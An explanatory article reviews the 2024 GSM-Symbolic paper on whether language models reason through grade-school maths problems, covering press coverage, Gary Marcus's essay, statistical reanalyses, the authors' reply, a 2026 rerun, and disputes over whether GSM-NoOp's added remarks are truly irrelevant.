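# The reception of the GSM-Symbolic paper: endorsements, criticisms and later tests

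## What the paper reported and how skeptics used it

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of school maths problems, also called GSM-Symbolic, for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper reported that models lose accuracy when familiar problems are given new numbers, extra steps or an irrelevant remark. It suggested that the models match patterns from the text they were trained on instead of reasoning.

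Iman Mirzadeh is the paper's first author and Mehrdad Farajtabar its senior author. All six authors did the work at Apple, one of them (Hooman Shahrokhi of Washington State University) as an intern. They posted the paper online in October 2024 and published it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025 (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, who criticised its statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, reported that it had received millions of views.

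Many people cared about the paper because it bore on whether large language models (LLMs) can be trusted with unfamiliar problems. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition and AI at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the reasoning in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024). A model with general reasoning abilities should cope with problems unlike those in its training data, but one that relies mostly on memorized patterns can't be trusted to.

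### The experiment

GSM-Symbolic builds on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,800 school maths word problems from 2021, 1,319 of them for testing. Developers widely use it to score language models. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the best models scored 95 percent by late 2024, up from GPT-3's 35 percent some three years earlier. Models may have become that much better at maths, but because the test is public, its questions could also have been in their training data, a problem called contamination, which inflates scores. A single score on a fixed set of questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

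Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 GSM8K test questions at random and turned each into a template, a word problem with variables in place of its names and numbers. In one of the original questions, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a new tube of bouncy balls. There are 62 toys in total, so the tube held 14 balls. In the template, Sophie can have any name, the nephew can become a cousin or a brother, each of the three counts can be anywhere between 5 and 100, and the total can be between 100 and 500, as long as the sum works out. The solution is the same subtraction every time, but the numbers tend to be larger. Sophie's total of 62 is below the template's minimum of 100, and the size of the numbers became one of the later complaints.

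The authors used software to check that each template reproduced the original answer, read ten generated samples per template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They then generated 50 versions from each template, and these 5,000 questions make up the GSM-Symbolic test set. They treated the set as 50 exams of 100 questions, each with one version of every original, so a model gets 50 scores, with an average and a spread. A model's variant drop is its accuracy on the 100 originals minus its accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, in percentage points.

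GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Most were fairly small open models (ones anyone can download) from Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French company Mistral. Four came from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. The two o1 models were early reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

Each model received an 8-shot prompt, with eight solved example problems before the question. The examples came from GSM8K, and each ended with a sentence stating the final answer. GSM-Symbolic set every model except the o1 pair to always choose the most likely next piece of text, which removes deliberate randomness from the replies. OpenAI's interface did not allow this setting for the o1 pair.

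GSM-Symbolic also has two harder versions, P1 and P2, which add one and two clauses respectively that change the answer. In one original question, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. P1 adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after the 25th minute, which lowers the cost to $24. P2 also takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, which lowers it to $18.

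GSM-NoOp adds a remark that the authors consider irrelevant to the answer. The name comes from programming, where a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.

### The scores

The 50 exams require the same reasoning steps, yet scores varied considerably between them. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Some variation is unavoidable when an exam has only 100 questions, and Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov dispute how many of the paper's findings exceed what chance would produce.

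Averages mostly fell as well. Phi-3.5-mini went from 88.0 percent on the 100 original questions to 82.1 on GSM-Symbolic, a drop of 5.9 points, and most of the other drops were between 3 and 8 points. In the paper's results table, 22 of the 25 models dropped, though the text says they all did. The exceptions were o1-mini and both versions of Meta's Llama3-8b. The base version of Llama3-8b appears to gain 13.6 points, but this may be an error, because the table gives it the same GSM-Symbolic score as the instruction-tuned version. The paper offers contamination as one explanation for the drops, since a model that has seen the original questions will do better on them than on fresh versions.

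The pattern across the harder sets is easiest to see side by side. These are accuracies in percent for five open models, as Mirzadeh and colleagues report them:

| Model | 100 originals | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
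| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Changing only the names in the problems lowered scores less than changing only the numbers. When only the names changed, a model's score on the original problems was much closer to the middle of its scores on the variants. GSM-Symbolic still called it "striking and concerning" that names mattered at all, since one would not expect new names to affect a schoolchild who understood the maths.

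The GSM-Symbolic paper took the drop in accuracy from the GSM-Symbolic problems to the P2 problems as a further sign of pattern matching, because accuracy seemed to fall faster than the number of reasoning steps rose. That inference looks weak, because a solver who knows the right procedure but occasionally slips would also do worse on longer problems. Mitchell describes a study by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy that calls this "noisy reasoning." The study found it, mixed with memorization and a bias toward probable-sounding answers, when models decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher. The GSM-Symbolic paper also acknowledges in a footnote that one added clause need not mean one added step, so it is unclear how fast the scores should have fallen.

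GSM-NoOp produced the largest falls and the example everybody remembers:

> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have?

The correct answer to the kiwi question is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, with a note that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The model o1-preview calculated his bill at last year's prices. The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 65%", is the drop in percentage points for Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7 on the whole GSM8K test and 18.0 on GSM-NoOp. The drop would be 67 points if measured from its score on the 100 original questions.

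*GSM-Symbolic* then replaced the eight examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, so that the model only had to repeat the demonstrated steps with new numbers. This made no real difference for models such as Phi-3 and Llama3-8b, although some weaker models improved a lot, which the paper calls notable but does not explain. It also tested eight examples that each contained a remark to ignore, but Llama3-8b did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is the best evidence in the paper for a problem deeper than an unfamiliar format. It assumes that the remarks are irrelevant, however, and a March 2026 rerun, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, attributes much of the drop in accuracy to remarks that a reader could reasonably take into account.

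### From hypothesis to headline

In the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues "hypothesize" that accuracy falls because current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. They also hedge their conclusion, writing that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". They are less careful about the models' understanding, writing that GSM-NoOp "exposes a critical flaw" in it.

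Farajtabar was blunter in a thread on X on October 10, 2024, writing that the team "found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". In this dispute, formal reasoning means applying rules to abstract variables, so that changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change the procedure. Read literally, his statement is narrow, because it concerns only one demanding kind of reasoning and because finding no evidence of that reasoning doesn't show that it is absent. The statement also fits some of the results better than others. GPT-4o scored 95.0 on the original questions and 94.9 on GSM-Symbolic, roughly as a formal reasoner would, so the argument that it doesn't reason formally has to depend on GSM-NoOp.

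Farajtabar also made a forecast in the thread. On whether more data, bigger models or more computing power could fix the problem, he wrote, "We don't think so!" The experiments give that forecast little support, because the most direct test covered only one small model and one kind of extra training. After further training on 10,000 P1 questions, Phi-3.5 did slightly better on P1 and worse on P2. Elsewhere Farajtabar was milder, and allowed that what the models do is "still a [weak] type of reasoning". Michael Hiltzik quoted that remark in a column for the Los Angeles Times, *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think* (2024).

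The full headline of that column continues "and possibly never will", and other headlines were just as strong. The news site AppleInsider titled its report *Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed because they cannot reason*. The discussion site Slashdot shared AppleInsider's text under a stronger headline, *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability to Reason*, which presented a hypothesis about formal reasoning as a proof about reasoning of any kind.

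AppleInsider's report wrongly credited the Apple study with concluding that "there is just no way you can build reliable agents on this foundation". The sentence comes from an essay by Gary Marcus.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, published *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning* on October 11, 2024, the day after Farajtabar's thread. In this short essay, he makes a case that goes well beyond the new paper.

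Marcus opens with GSM-NoOp, which he calls "particularly damning", and with Farajtabar's remark that changing names can alter results by about 10 percent. He then says that none of this is new. Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had shown in 2017 that distracting material causes language systems to make errors, and Marcus and Ernest Davis had cited that study in their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*. He concludes that you can't build reliable agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, if an irrelevant word or two changes the answer.

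The rest of the evidence concerns problem size. A team led by Subbarao Kambhampati had found that o1 did acceptably on small planning problems but quickly got worse as the problems grew. Both o1 and older models also got worse at multiplication as the numbers got longer, whereas a calculator would score 100 percent. Marcus adds that models break the rules of chess. He also suspects that Tesla's robotaxis will struggle in unusual situations, but admits that nobody outside the company is likely to get the data. Defenders of language models tend to dismiss each error as a one-off, but Marcus replies that these errors are "too broad and systematic for that".

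Marcus concludes, as he argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, that symbol manipulation "must be part of the mix". In symbol manipulation, a system represents knowledge as variables and operations over them, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. He calls neurosymbolic AI, which combines this approach with neural networks, "likely a necessary condition for going forward".

Only the opening of this argument rests on the Apple paper. The precedent, the planning results, the multiplication and chess examples, and the thesis about symbols all come from elsewhere. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test agents or neurosymbolic systems. They call for research into AI "capable of formal reasoning" but don't say how to build it.

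The separate pieces of evidence also differ in what they can show. Jia and Liang's systems predate today's language models, so their failure shows that distraction is an old weakness of neural networks, but not whether it is permanent. The drop in accuracy on larger problems is ambiguous in the same way as the P1 and P2 results, since a system that reasons but makes random errors would also do worse as problems grow. Under either interpretation, a system that makes frequent errors is unreliable. But Marcus's claim that symbols are necessary also requires the premise that neural networks won't overcome these failures without built-in symbolic machinery, and the evidence for that premise comes from 25 years of earlier argument.

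In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) noted that the new OpenAI model writes itself compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar puzzle environments and works from them, and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product did so. This supports the view that symbols help. It also gives some reason to question the 2024 essay's doubt that an "LLM-compatible solution" was in reach, although, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how the system works and nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

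### Other readers

Other skeptics soon cited the paper. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning puzzles, called it "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile". He said the view that language models can't do logic had been heresy in early 2023 and was becoming conventional wisdom. The Decoder pointed to some contrary evidence, including o1's success on machine-learning engineering tasks, and suggested that the disagreement came partly from vague words like "reasoning" and "logic".

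Brodsky's *AI's mathematical mirage* quotes Ash Minhas of IBM as saying that the paper had "fundamentally proven that LLMs can't reason". It also reports a caution from his colleague Jess Bozorg, who pointed out that the authors had not specified what kinds of irrelevant remarks they used, or how many. Minhas wondered whether OpenAI's model had held up well because its training data included problems of this type, and said, "Maybe it's still just doing pattern matching". That may be so, but if high scores are attributed to pattern matching as well as low ones, no score on this test could count in a model's favor.

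Mind Matters, a site whose publisher is committed to human exceptionalism, quoted Marcus's essay and suggested that some kinds of thinking perhaps "just can’t be mechanized", although Marcus had argued for a different kind of machine.

Some news reports described the paper more carefully than others. *Apple study*, on the German site heise online, called logical thinking in AI "hardly verifiable" and "very fragile", which is close to the paper's wording. MacRumors' *Apple Study Reveals Critical Flaws in AI's Logical Reasoning Abilities* (2024) also stayed nearer to the paper than AppleInsider had. Harrison Dupré's article for Futurism quoted the "hypothesize" sentence in full, but under a less tentative title, *Top “Reasoning” AI Models Can be Brought to Their Knees*. Hiltzik wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the models "consistently got it wrong" on the kiwi question. This is an overstatement,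 because the paper prints two wrong answers and reports that a majority of models are misled by such remarks.

BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* accepted the skeptical conclusion but also reported evidence against it. GPT-4o's score had fallen only from 95.2 percent on GSM8K to 94.9 percent on GSM-Symbolic, and o1-preview had answered the kiwi question correctly when BGR's reporter tried it. A single try proves little about a model whose replies vary from run to run, but it shows that the mistake wasn't inevitable.

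Within weeks of the paper's release, Mitchell noted that GPT-4o's accuracy fell only minimally, but also that irrelevant remarks easily fooled even the best models. She also reported the objections of more optimistic readers, who thought the paper's conclusion was too strong and that better prompts might fix the failures. Mitchell found these objections a bit selective, since many people had accepted success on the original GSM8K as proof of reasoning without asking for any test of robustness.

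Mitchell gave more weight to the question of whether people would also do worse on the altered problems. The authors had tested no humans, so their comparisons with schoolchildren were guesses. Mitchell guessed that many people would do worse, but that humans, perhaps unlike language models, can overcome such biases by stopping to think. She said in October 2024 that there was "no consensus about the conclusion" on whether the models reason.

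## Statistical reanalyses and the authors' reply

Each variant drop compares a model's GSM-Symbolic score, which comes from 5,000 questions, with its score on the originals, which comes from only 100. The score on the originals is much less precise, since a few lucky or unlucky answers can move it by several points.

The statistical significance of Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop, from 88.0 percent to 82.1, depends on whether the 88.0 is treated as exact. The model's scores on the 50 exams have a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so the standard error of their average (the typical error that comes from having only 50 exams) is 3.38 divided by the square root of 50, or 0.48. If the 88.0 is treated as exact, the drop is about 12 standard errors, far too large for chance. But the 88.0 is also an estimate, based on 100 answers, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. With both errors included,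 the drop is only about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of 2.

The same model scored 84.9 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, about 3 points lower than on the 100 originals. Generating more exams wouldn't make the baseline more precise, because each template has just one original question. Only adding templates would, and halving the error would take 400 in total.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used no significance test in the first version of the paper. They observed that a model's score on the originals was often more than one standard deviation from its exam average, usually above it. A score lands that far above the average by chance about one time in six.

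The version that Mirzadeh and colleagues published at ICLR added a one-sample t-test of whether the average of the 50 exam scores differed from the score on the originals, which the test treated as exact. The difference was significant for "an overwhelming majority of models", with Llama3-8b and GPT-4o as the exceptions. One significant result was an improvement by o1-mini, from 93.0 on the originals to an average of 94.5. Its p-value (the probability of so large a difference if only chance were at work) was below 0.001, although two more right answers on the originals would have erased the gain.

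### What chance predicts

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov criticised the paper's statistics on Substack in November 2024 and later published a revised version in ICLR Blogposts as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They began with the variation in scores between test sets, which the paper had presented as noteworthy in itself.

Their analysis treats each answer as an independent event with a fixed probability *p* of being right, like the toss of a weighted coin. The number of right answers in an exam of *N* questions then has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). For Phi-3.5-mini, this formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points between exams, while the paper reports 3.4. For Gemma2-9b-it, the figures are 4.1 and 3.0. Both models' scores therefore varied less than the formula predicts.

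Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because some templates are easier for a model than others. A model that always solved 80 templates and always failed the other 20 would score exactly 80 on every exam, though the formula would predict a standard deviation of 4 points. The formula is therefore somewhat too cautious for judging the drops. An alternative is to treat the original questions as one more exam and compare the drop with the spread that the paper observed. Phi-3.5-mini's drop is then about 1.7 standard deviations, still short of the threshold, but Gemma2-9b-it's drop of 7.9 points is about 2.6.

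The formula also predicts a wider spread on the harder sets, P1 and P2. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, scores should spread out as they fall from 80 or 90 percent towards 50. The paper instead took the wider spread as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula predicts a rise from 3.8 points on GSM-Symbolic to 5.0 on P2, while the paper reports a rise from 3.4 to 6.3. Chance therefore explains the direction of the change but not its full size, unless the P2 exams had fewer than the 100 questions the paper describes.

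Ivanova and colleagues tested the drops themselves with Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions and allows for error in both. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference between the originals and GSM-Symbolic was not significant at the 5 percent level. Three models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

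Two of those four results rest on doubtful data. In the paper's results table, Gemma-7b has the same GSM-Symbolic average and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version, 25.6 and 3.25, although the two models scored 50.0 and 33.0 on the originals. The same is true of Llama3-8b, whose apparent gain was already suspect. Separately trained models are unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so somebody probably copied a row. Three more pairs of Gemma models have identical scores on both GSM-Symbolic and the originals, which leaves 20 distinct GSM-Symbolic results for 25 models. Without Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, the only significant results left are the declines of Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1.

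The other models' accuracy may also have dropped, but the experiment was too small to tell for each model individually. For a model like Phi-3.5-mini, a drop must be around 8 points to be significant under Fisher's test, and most of the reported drops were smaller.

Taken together, the models provide some evidence of a decline. In the ICLR Blogposts version, the three critics applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the gains. Because related models tend to succeed and fail together, the critics tested seven models, the largest recent one from each family, and repeated the test with the smallest ones. The p-values were 0.047 and 0.078, and the critics call this "some, albeit weak, evidence". Even that may overstate the evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened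 to have easy numbers, every family would drop together without contamination or a failure of reasoning.

On GSM-NoOp, by contrast, every model did significantly worse than on the originals. The Wilcoxon p-value was 0.016 for both groups, the lowest the test can give with seven models. The critics considered these results the most interesting in the paper for the debate about reasoning and pattern matching.

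### The size of the numbers

Even if the drop is real, larger numbers could have caused it. The original question about Sophie's toys had 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls, but the template made from it starts at 100 toys and 85 balls, so it can't generate the original. Ivanova and colleagues argue that models would do worse on such versions even if they chose every operation correctly, because models make more arithmetic mistakes with longer numbers. They consider calculation mechanical and don't think it should count as part of reasoning.

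They gave Phi-3.5-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct additions of various lengths and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. They compared the paper's number ranges with smaller ones that include the original values. With the smaller ranges, the estimate for Llama3-8b-instruct rose only from 98.2 to 99.0 percent. The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini rose from 82.1 to 86.6 percent, and this 4.5-point difference is close to the model's entire drop in accuracy on the variants.

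The estimates for Phi-3.5-mini are probably too pessimistic. They imply that it would miscalculate in 13 percent of the small-number versions of an easy problem, yet it got only 12 percent of the original problems wrong for any reason. Results from one template also may not hold for the other 99.

Mirzadeh and colleagues addressed the issue in an appendix to the ICLR version. They wrote that they had kept the number ranges close to the original values but had to widen them slightly to get enough valid versions of each question. They tested Gemma2-9b-it and Phi-3-medium on plain arithmetic, and both models were right at least 98.6 percent of the time in all four operations for answers of up to three digits. They also checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote while solving the word problems, and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic.

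That small gap matters because one wrong equation usually makes the final answer wrong. In a problem with four equations, a model that gets each one right 98.9 percent of the time will get all four right 95.7 percent of the time. At 98.3 percent per equation, the figure is 93.4 percent. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for about 2 points of Gemma2-9b-it's 7.9-point drop, which is over a quarter of it but not most of it.

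The appendix is more convincing about P2, where 97.1 percent of the equations were correct. At that rate, miscalculation would make only about 16 percent of the answers wrong even with six equations per problem, but Gemma2-9b-it got 58 percent wrong.

### The ideal reasoner

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov in a later revision. They thanked the three for their analysis but wrote that they hold a "fundamentally different philosophical view of reasoning". They argue that an ideal reasoner does not answer each question correctly with some fixed probability. If it understands a question, it solves every version in which only the names differ, and otherwise it fails them all. Its score would be the same on every renamed exam, so they count any spread in scores against a model. Renaming also leaves the numbers unchanged, so the objection about arithmetic does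 not apply.

They illustrate this with a pupil who can solve all grade-school problems and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil scores 10 out of 20 every time, and describing this as a 50 percent chance of solving each question would be misleading. Unlike the pupil, Gemma2-9b sometimes fails renamed versions of questions that it solved in their original form, and the authors report a similar pattern for other models.

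The authors also concede that it is reasonable to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, though not useful for their purposes, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. They leave it to the reader to decide which assumptions are better. The GSM-Symbolic abstract originally said that "the performance of all models declines" when only the numbers change. By the ICLR version, Mirzadeh and colleagues had already removed the word "all" from the abstract, but not from the introduction.

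The argument about renaming has some force. All the models except the o1 pair ran without deliberate randomness, so if one of them solves a question and then fails a renamed copy, the new name made the difference. Formal reasoning, in the sense used in this dispute, rules that out. But a single mistake is enough to fail this standard, so it can't distinguish a model that matches patterns from one that follows the right procedure and occasionally makes an error. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that people make such mistakes too, and say they believe the variation in humans is "extremely small", but they didn't measure it.

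The argument also doesn't justify the t-test. One renamed copy with a different result is enough to show that a model isn't perfectly consistent, whatever the average drop. The average drop matters for testing whether a model does worse on new versions than on the published ones, as it would if it had memorized the published ones. That test has to account for the error in the baseline, and Fisher's test, though rather cautious, is much closer to what is needed.

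### A rerun of 20 models

The critics had to rely on published averages. In 2026, three other researchers reran 20 of the 25 models, which gave them every individual answer. They left out OpenAI's four models and Phi-3-small, which they couldn't run on their hardware.

They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a kind of regression. It gives each template its own level of difficulty (a "random intercept") and estimates how much a new version changes the odds of a right answer. This avoids the main weakness of the coin-toss analysis, which does not account for differences between templates.

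Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions, and the average drop was 5.3 points. The drop was significant for eight models. But 20 tests at the 5 percent level would produce about one false positive on average even if there were no real differences. After a standard correction for multiple testing, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

The table shows the eight models, with drops in percentage points. An odds ratio of 1 means the new versions made no difference, and lower values mean a larger decline. The last column adjusts for the size of the numbers in each question.

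| Model | Drop in the paper | Drop in the rerun | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 7.4 | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma2-9b | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.9 | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Llama3-8b | −13.6 | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2b | 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
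| Mathstral-7b | 6.0 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The rerun also supports the suspicion about the repeated rows. Llama3-8b's gain of 13.6 points became a drop of 7.6, and Gemma-7b's drop of 24.4 points, the largest in the paper, shrank to 0.3. Other scores also changed, some by more than 20 points. The paper didn't record exact model versions, and the researchers think the most likely cause is that the downloadable models had changed since 2024. Small differences in the prompt may also have contributed.

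The rerun supports the critics on number size. The researchers compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, meaning that for some cutoff, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in GSM-Symbolic. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, which contradicts the authors' statement that the range "does not increase significantly".

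Once the researchers allowed for number size, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight models: Phi-2, Gemma2-9b, Llama3-8b and Mathstral-7b. Among the other four, Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved considerably closer to 1, from 0.33 to 0.59, but Gemma-2b's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Gemma-2b's drop stopped being significant mainly because the estimate was already uncertain, so the results do not show that large numbers explain all four drops.

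The researchers then changed the prompt for these eight models, keeping the same eight example problems but rewriting the solutions in four ways. Two versions used plain English, one of them with a list of the known and unknown quantities. The other two used short Python programs, so the model chose the operations and a computer did the arithmetic. With the plain English solutions, the drop stayed significant for Phi-2 and Gemma-2b, and with the added list only for Phi-2. With the simpler programs it was barely significant for Phi-3.5-mini, and with the more structured programs it was not significant for any of the models.

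Phi-2's results are the clearest sign that arithmetic matters. With the original prompt, it scored 60.0 on the original questions and 39.7 on GSM-Symbolic. When it wrote simple programs, it scored 63.0 and 66.6. The model could evidently set up most of the new versions it had been failing. Part of the improvement may have another cause, though, because Phi-2 also left many questions blank under the original prompt.

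For Phi-3.5-mini, the gap closed because its score on the original questions fell further than its GSM-Symbolic score. With the simpler plain-English prompt, the score on the originals dropped from 87.0 to 73.0, and the GSM-Symbolic score dropped from 79.4 to 72.8. This would be expected if the familiar prompt had helped the model recall familiar questions, but the researchers say they can't rule out ordinary sensitivity to format.

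They conclude that the models fail for different reasons. For just two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, the only explanation they found was the repetition of learned patterns. They reached it by ruling out other explanations, and neither model's drop in performance is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is more a hypothesis to test than a finding.

All 20 models were open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and none was newer than those in the original study. The rerun therefore can't show how the strongest models of 2024 or 2026 would do. It also left out GSM-NoOp, where Gemma2-9b-it's score fell by 65 points, a drop so large that the imprecision of a 100-question baseline hardly matters.

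## Whether the irrelevant remarks were irrelevant

Scores on GSM-NoOp were far below even those on GSM-Symbolic, which uses the same templates, so neither chance nor larger numbers can explain the drops. That leaves the added remarks in dispute. They test reasoning only if a good solver would ignore them, and Mirzadeh and colleagues designed them to be "seemingly relevant".

### The conversational objection

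The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to cooperate. One of his rules for speakers, the maxim of relation, is to be relevant. Listeners rely on this rule, so when somebody mentions a detail, they look for a way it matters. A person who hears that five of Oliver's kiwis were small may conclude that the small ones shouldn't be counted.

*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post published three days after Marcus's essay, applies this argument to the kiwi question. Its author imagines a well-meaning friend asking the question in a pub, and would take the friend to mean that a kiwi has to reach a certain size to be included. The author thinks a test is different because years of school have taught people to suspect such questions.

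The objection is strongest for a question about bread. Somebody buys ten sourdough loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each from a café. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins"? The intended answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. But the question makes the donation a condition, and the "if" has no purpose unless the donation affects the answer. In one reply, the model explained that it was working out the cost of "what you're actually keeping". The literal answer is still $60, but a person who asked the question this way might well want $39.

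The objection is weaker for the kiwi problem. The word "but" does suggest that the small kiwis are an exception. Grice's maxim implies only that their size matters somehow, though, and the solver has to invent the rule that small kiwis don't count. Neither o1-mini's answer nor Llama3-8b's included a reason for that rule. Llama3-8b's answer was only that the five were smaller, "so we subtract 5".

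The objection is weak for the problem about Liam's school supplies. The question is what he should pay now, and it gives the current price of each item, so the answer is $291. A reader who thought the remark about inflation mattered might suppose that the listed prices were out of date, but would then raise them. o1-preview lowered them and answered $261.90, which it's hard to imagine anyone asking the question would want.

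The arithmetic is correct in all of these replies, so any mistake the models made was in turning the story into a calculation. A solver has to decide what the variables are before it can apply formal rules to them, so GSM-NoOp tests interpretation at least as much as formal reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because the problems in their training data contained only necessary information. A model that learned from such problems would tend to use every number. On the kiwi question, this habit is hard to distinguish from following Grice's maxim, since both lead to 185. But the paper also reports that models often turn a "discount" into a multiplication whatever the context, and a habit like that explains the $261.90 answer to Liam's question much better than an assumption about what the speaker meant.

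More obviously irrelevant remarks would avoid some of the ambiguity. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already built such a test, GSM-IC, from 100 base problems. Some of their added sentences stay on the topic of the problem, while others give a character's shoe size or the number of books the character has read. They took particular care with anything people might share, such as money, because a sentence about a relative's savings could change the answer if the family pools its money. The GSM-Symbolic paper describes no comparable precaution for its remarks.

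A remark with no connection to the story makes the problem read oddly. *DIMSUM* (2025), a paper on giving models the logical relations between the clauses of a problem, left GSM-IC out of its tests for this reason. Its example is a remark about a brother's shoe size, which it says makes the text "kind of incoherent". Test designers have to compromise, because a remark that fits the story gives the solver some reason to use it, while one that doesn't fit is easier to recognise as a distraction.

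### Warnings and worked examples

If the models misjudge the purpose of the question, explaining the purpose should help. *The grice that damned LLMs* describes a test of this with a free version of ChatGPT. The prompt said that the kiwi question came from an intelligence test, and that such tests can include irrelevant information "with the intent to mislead". ChatGPT identified the remark about size as irrelevant and answered 190. This was a single try, with no run without the warning for comparison. BGR's reporter had already received the correct answer from o1-preview without such a warning.

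According to *Flaws in Apple's AI Reasoning Benchmark*, a video transcript on the site Learning Library, the blogger Andrew Mayne added a line to the top of the prompt warning that there might be something odd about the question, and performance "improved by 90%". The transcript gives no sample size, model or starting score, so the figure is hard to interpret. It can't mean that GPT-4o's score rose by 90 percent of its original value, because that would take it from 63.1 percent to 120. The same relative rise would take Phi-3-mini from 18 percent to only 34, still far below its 80.7 on GSM-Symbolic. It is also unclear which questions Mayne used, since Apple has not released GSM-NoOp.

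The speaker in the video argues that GSM-NoOp measures both reasoning and naivety. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so the chatbots treat every question as sincere unless told otherwise. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a test of what models can do, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to rely on them, because real emails and documents are full of incidental details that nobody marks as irrelevant.

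The paper's own prompting experiments suggest otherwise, at least for small models, because solved examples did not restore the accuracy of Phi-3 or Llama3-8b. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of a deeper problem than GSM-IC had shown, since that earlier work focused on prompting techniques.

The experiment whose examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions answers the conversational objection better than the one that used eight solved versions of the same question. None of those eight versions contained a remark, so a new remark might seem more significant because it was the only addition. When the examples come from other GSM-NoOp questions, all eight show the solver ignoring a remark. A person who had read them would probably learn to ignore the new remark too, but Llama3-8b did not.

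Still, examples differ from a warning because they never state the rule in words, and a small model may fail to infer it. The paper doesn't report a test with an explicit warning, and the published results with new examples don't cover GPT-4o or the o1 models. It remains uncertain whether a warning would have restored the accuracy of the strongest models of 2024.

### How people do on such problems

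A direct comparison with people would help to show whether the models' answers are reasonable. Nobody appears to have published one for GSM-NoOp, and outsiders can't run it without the questions.

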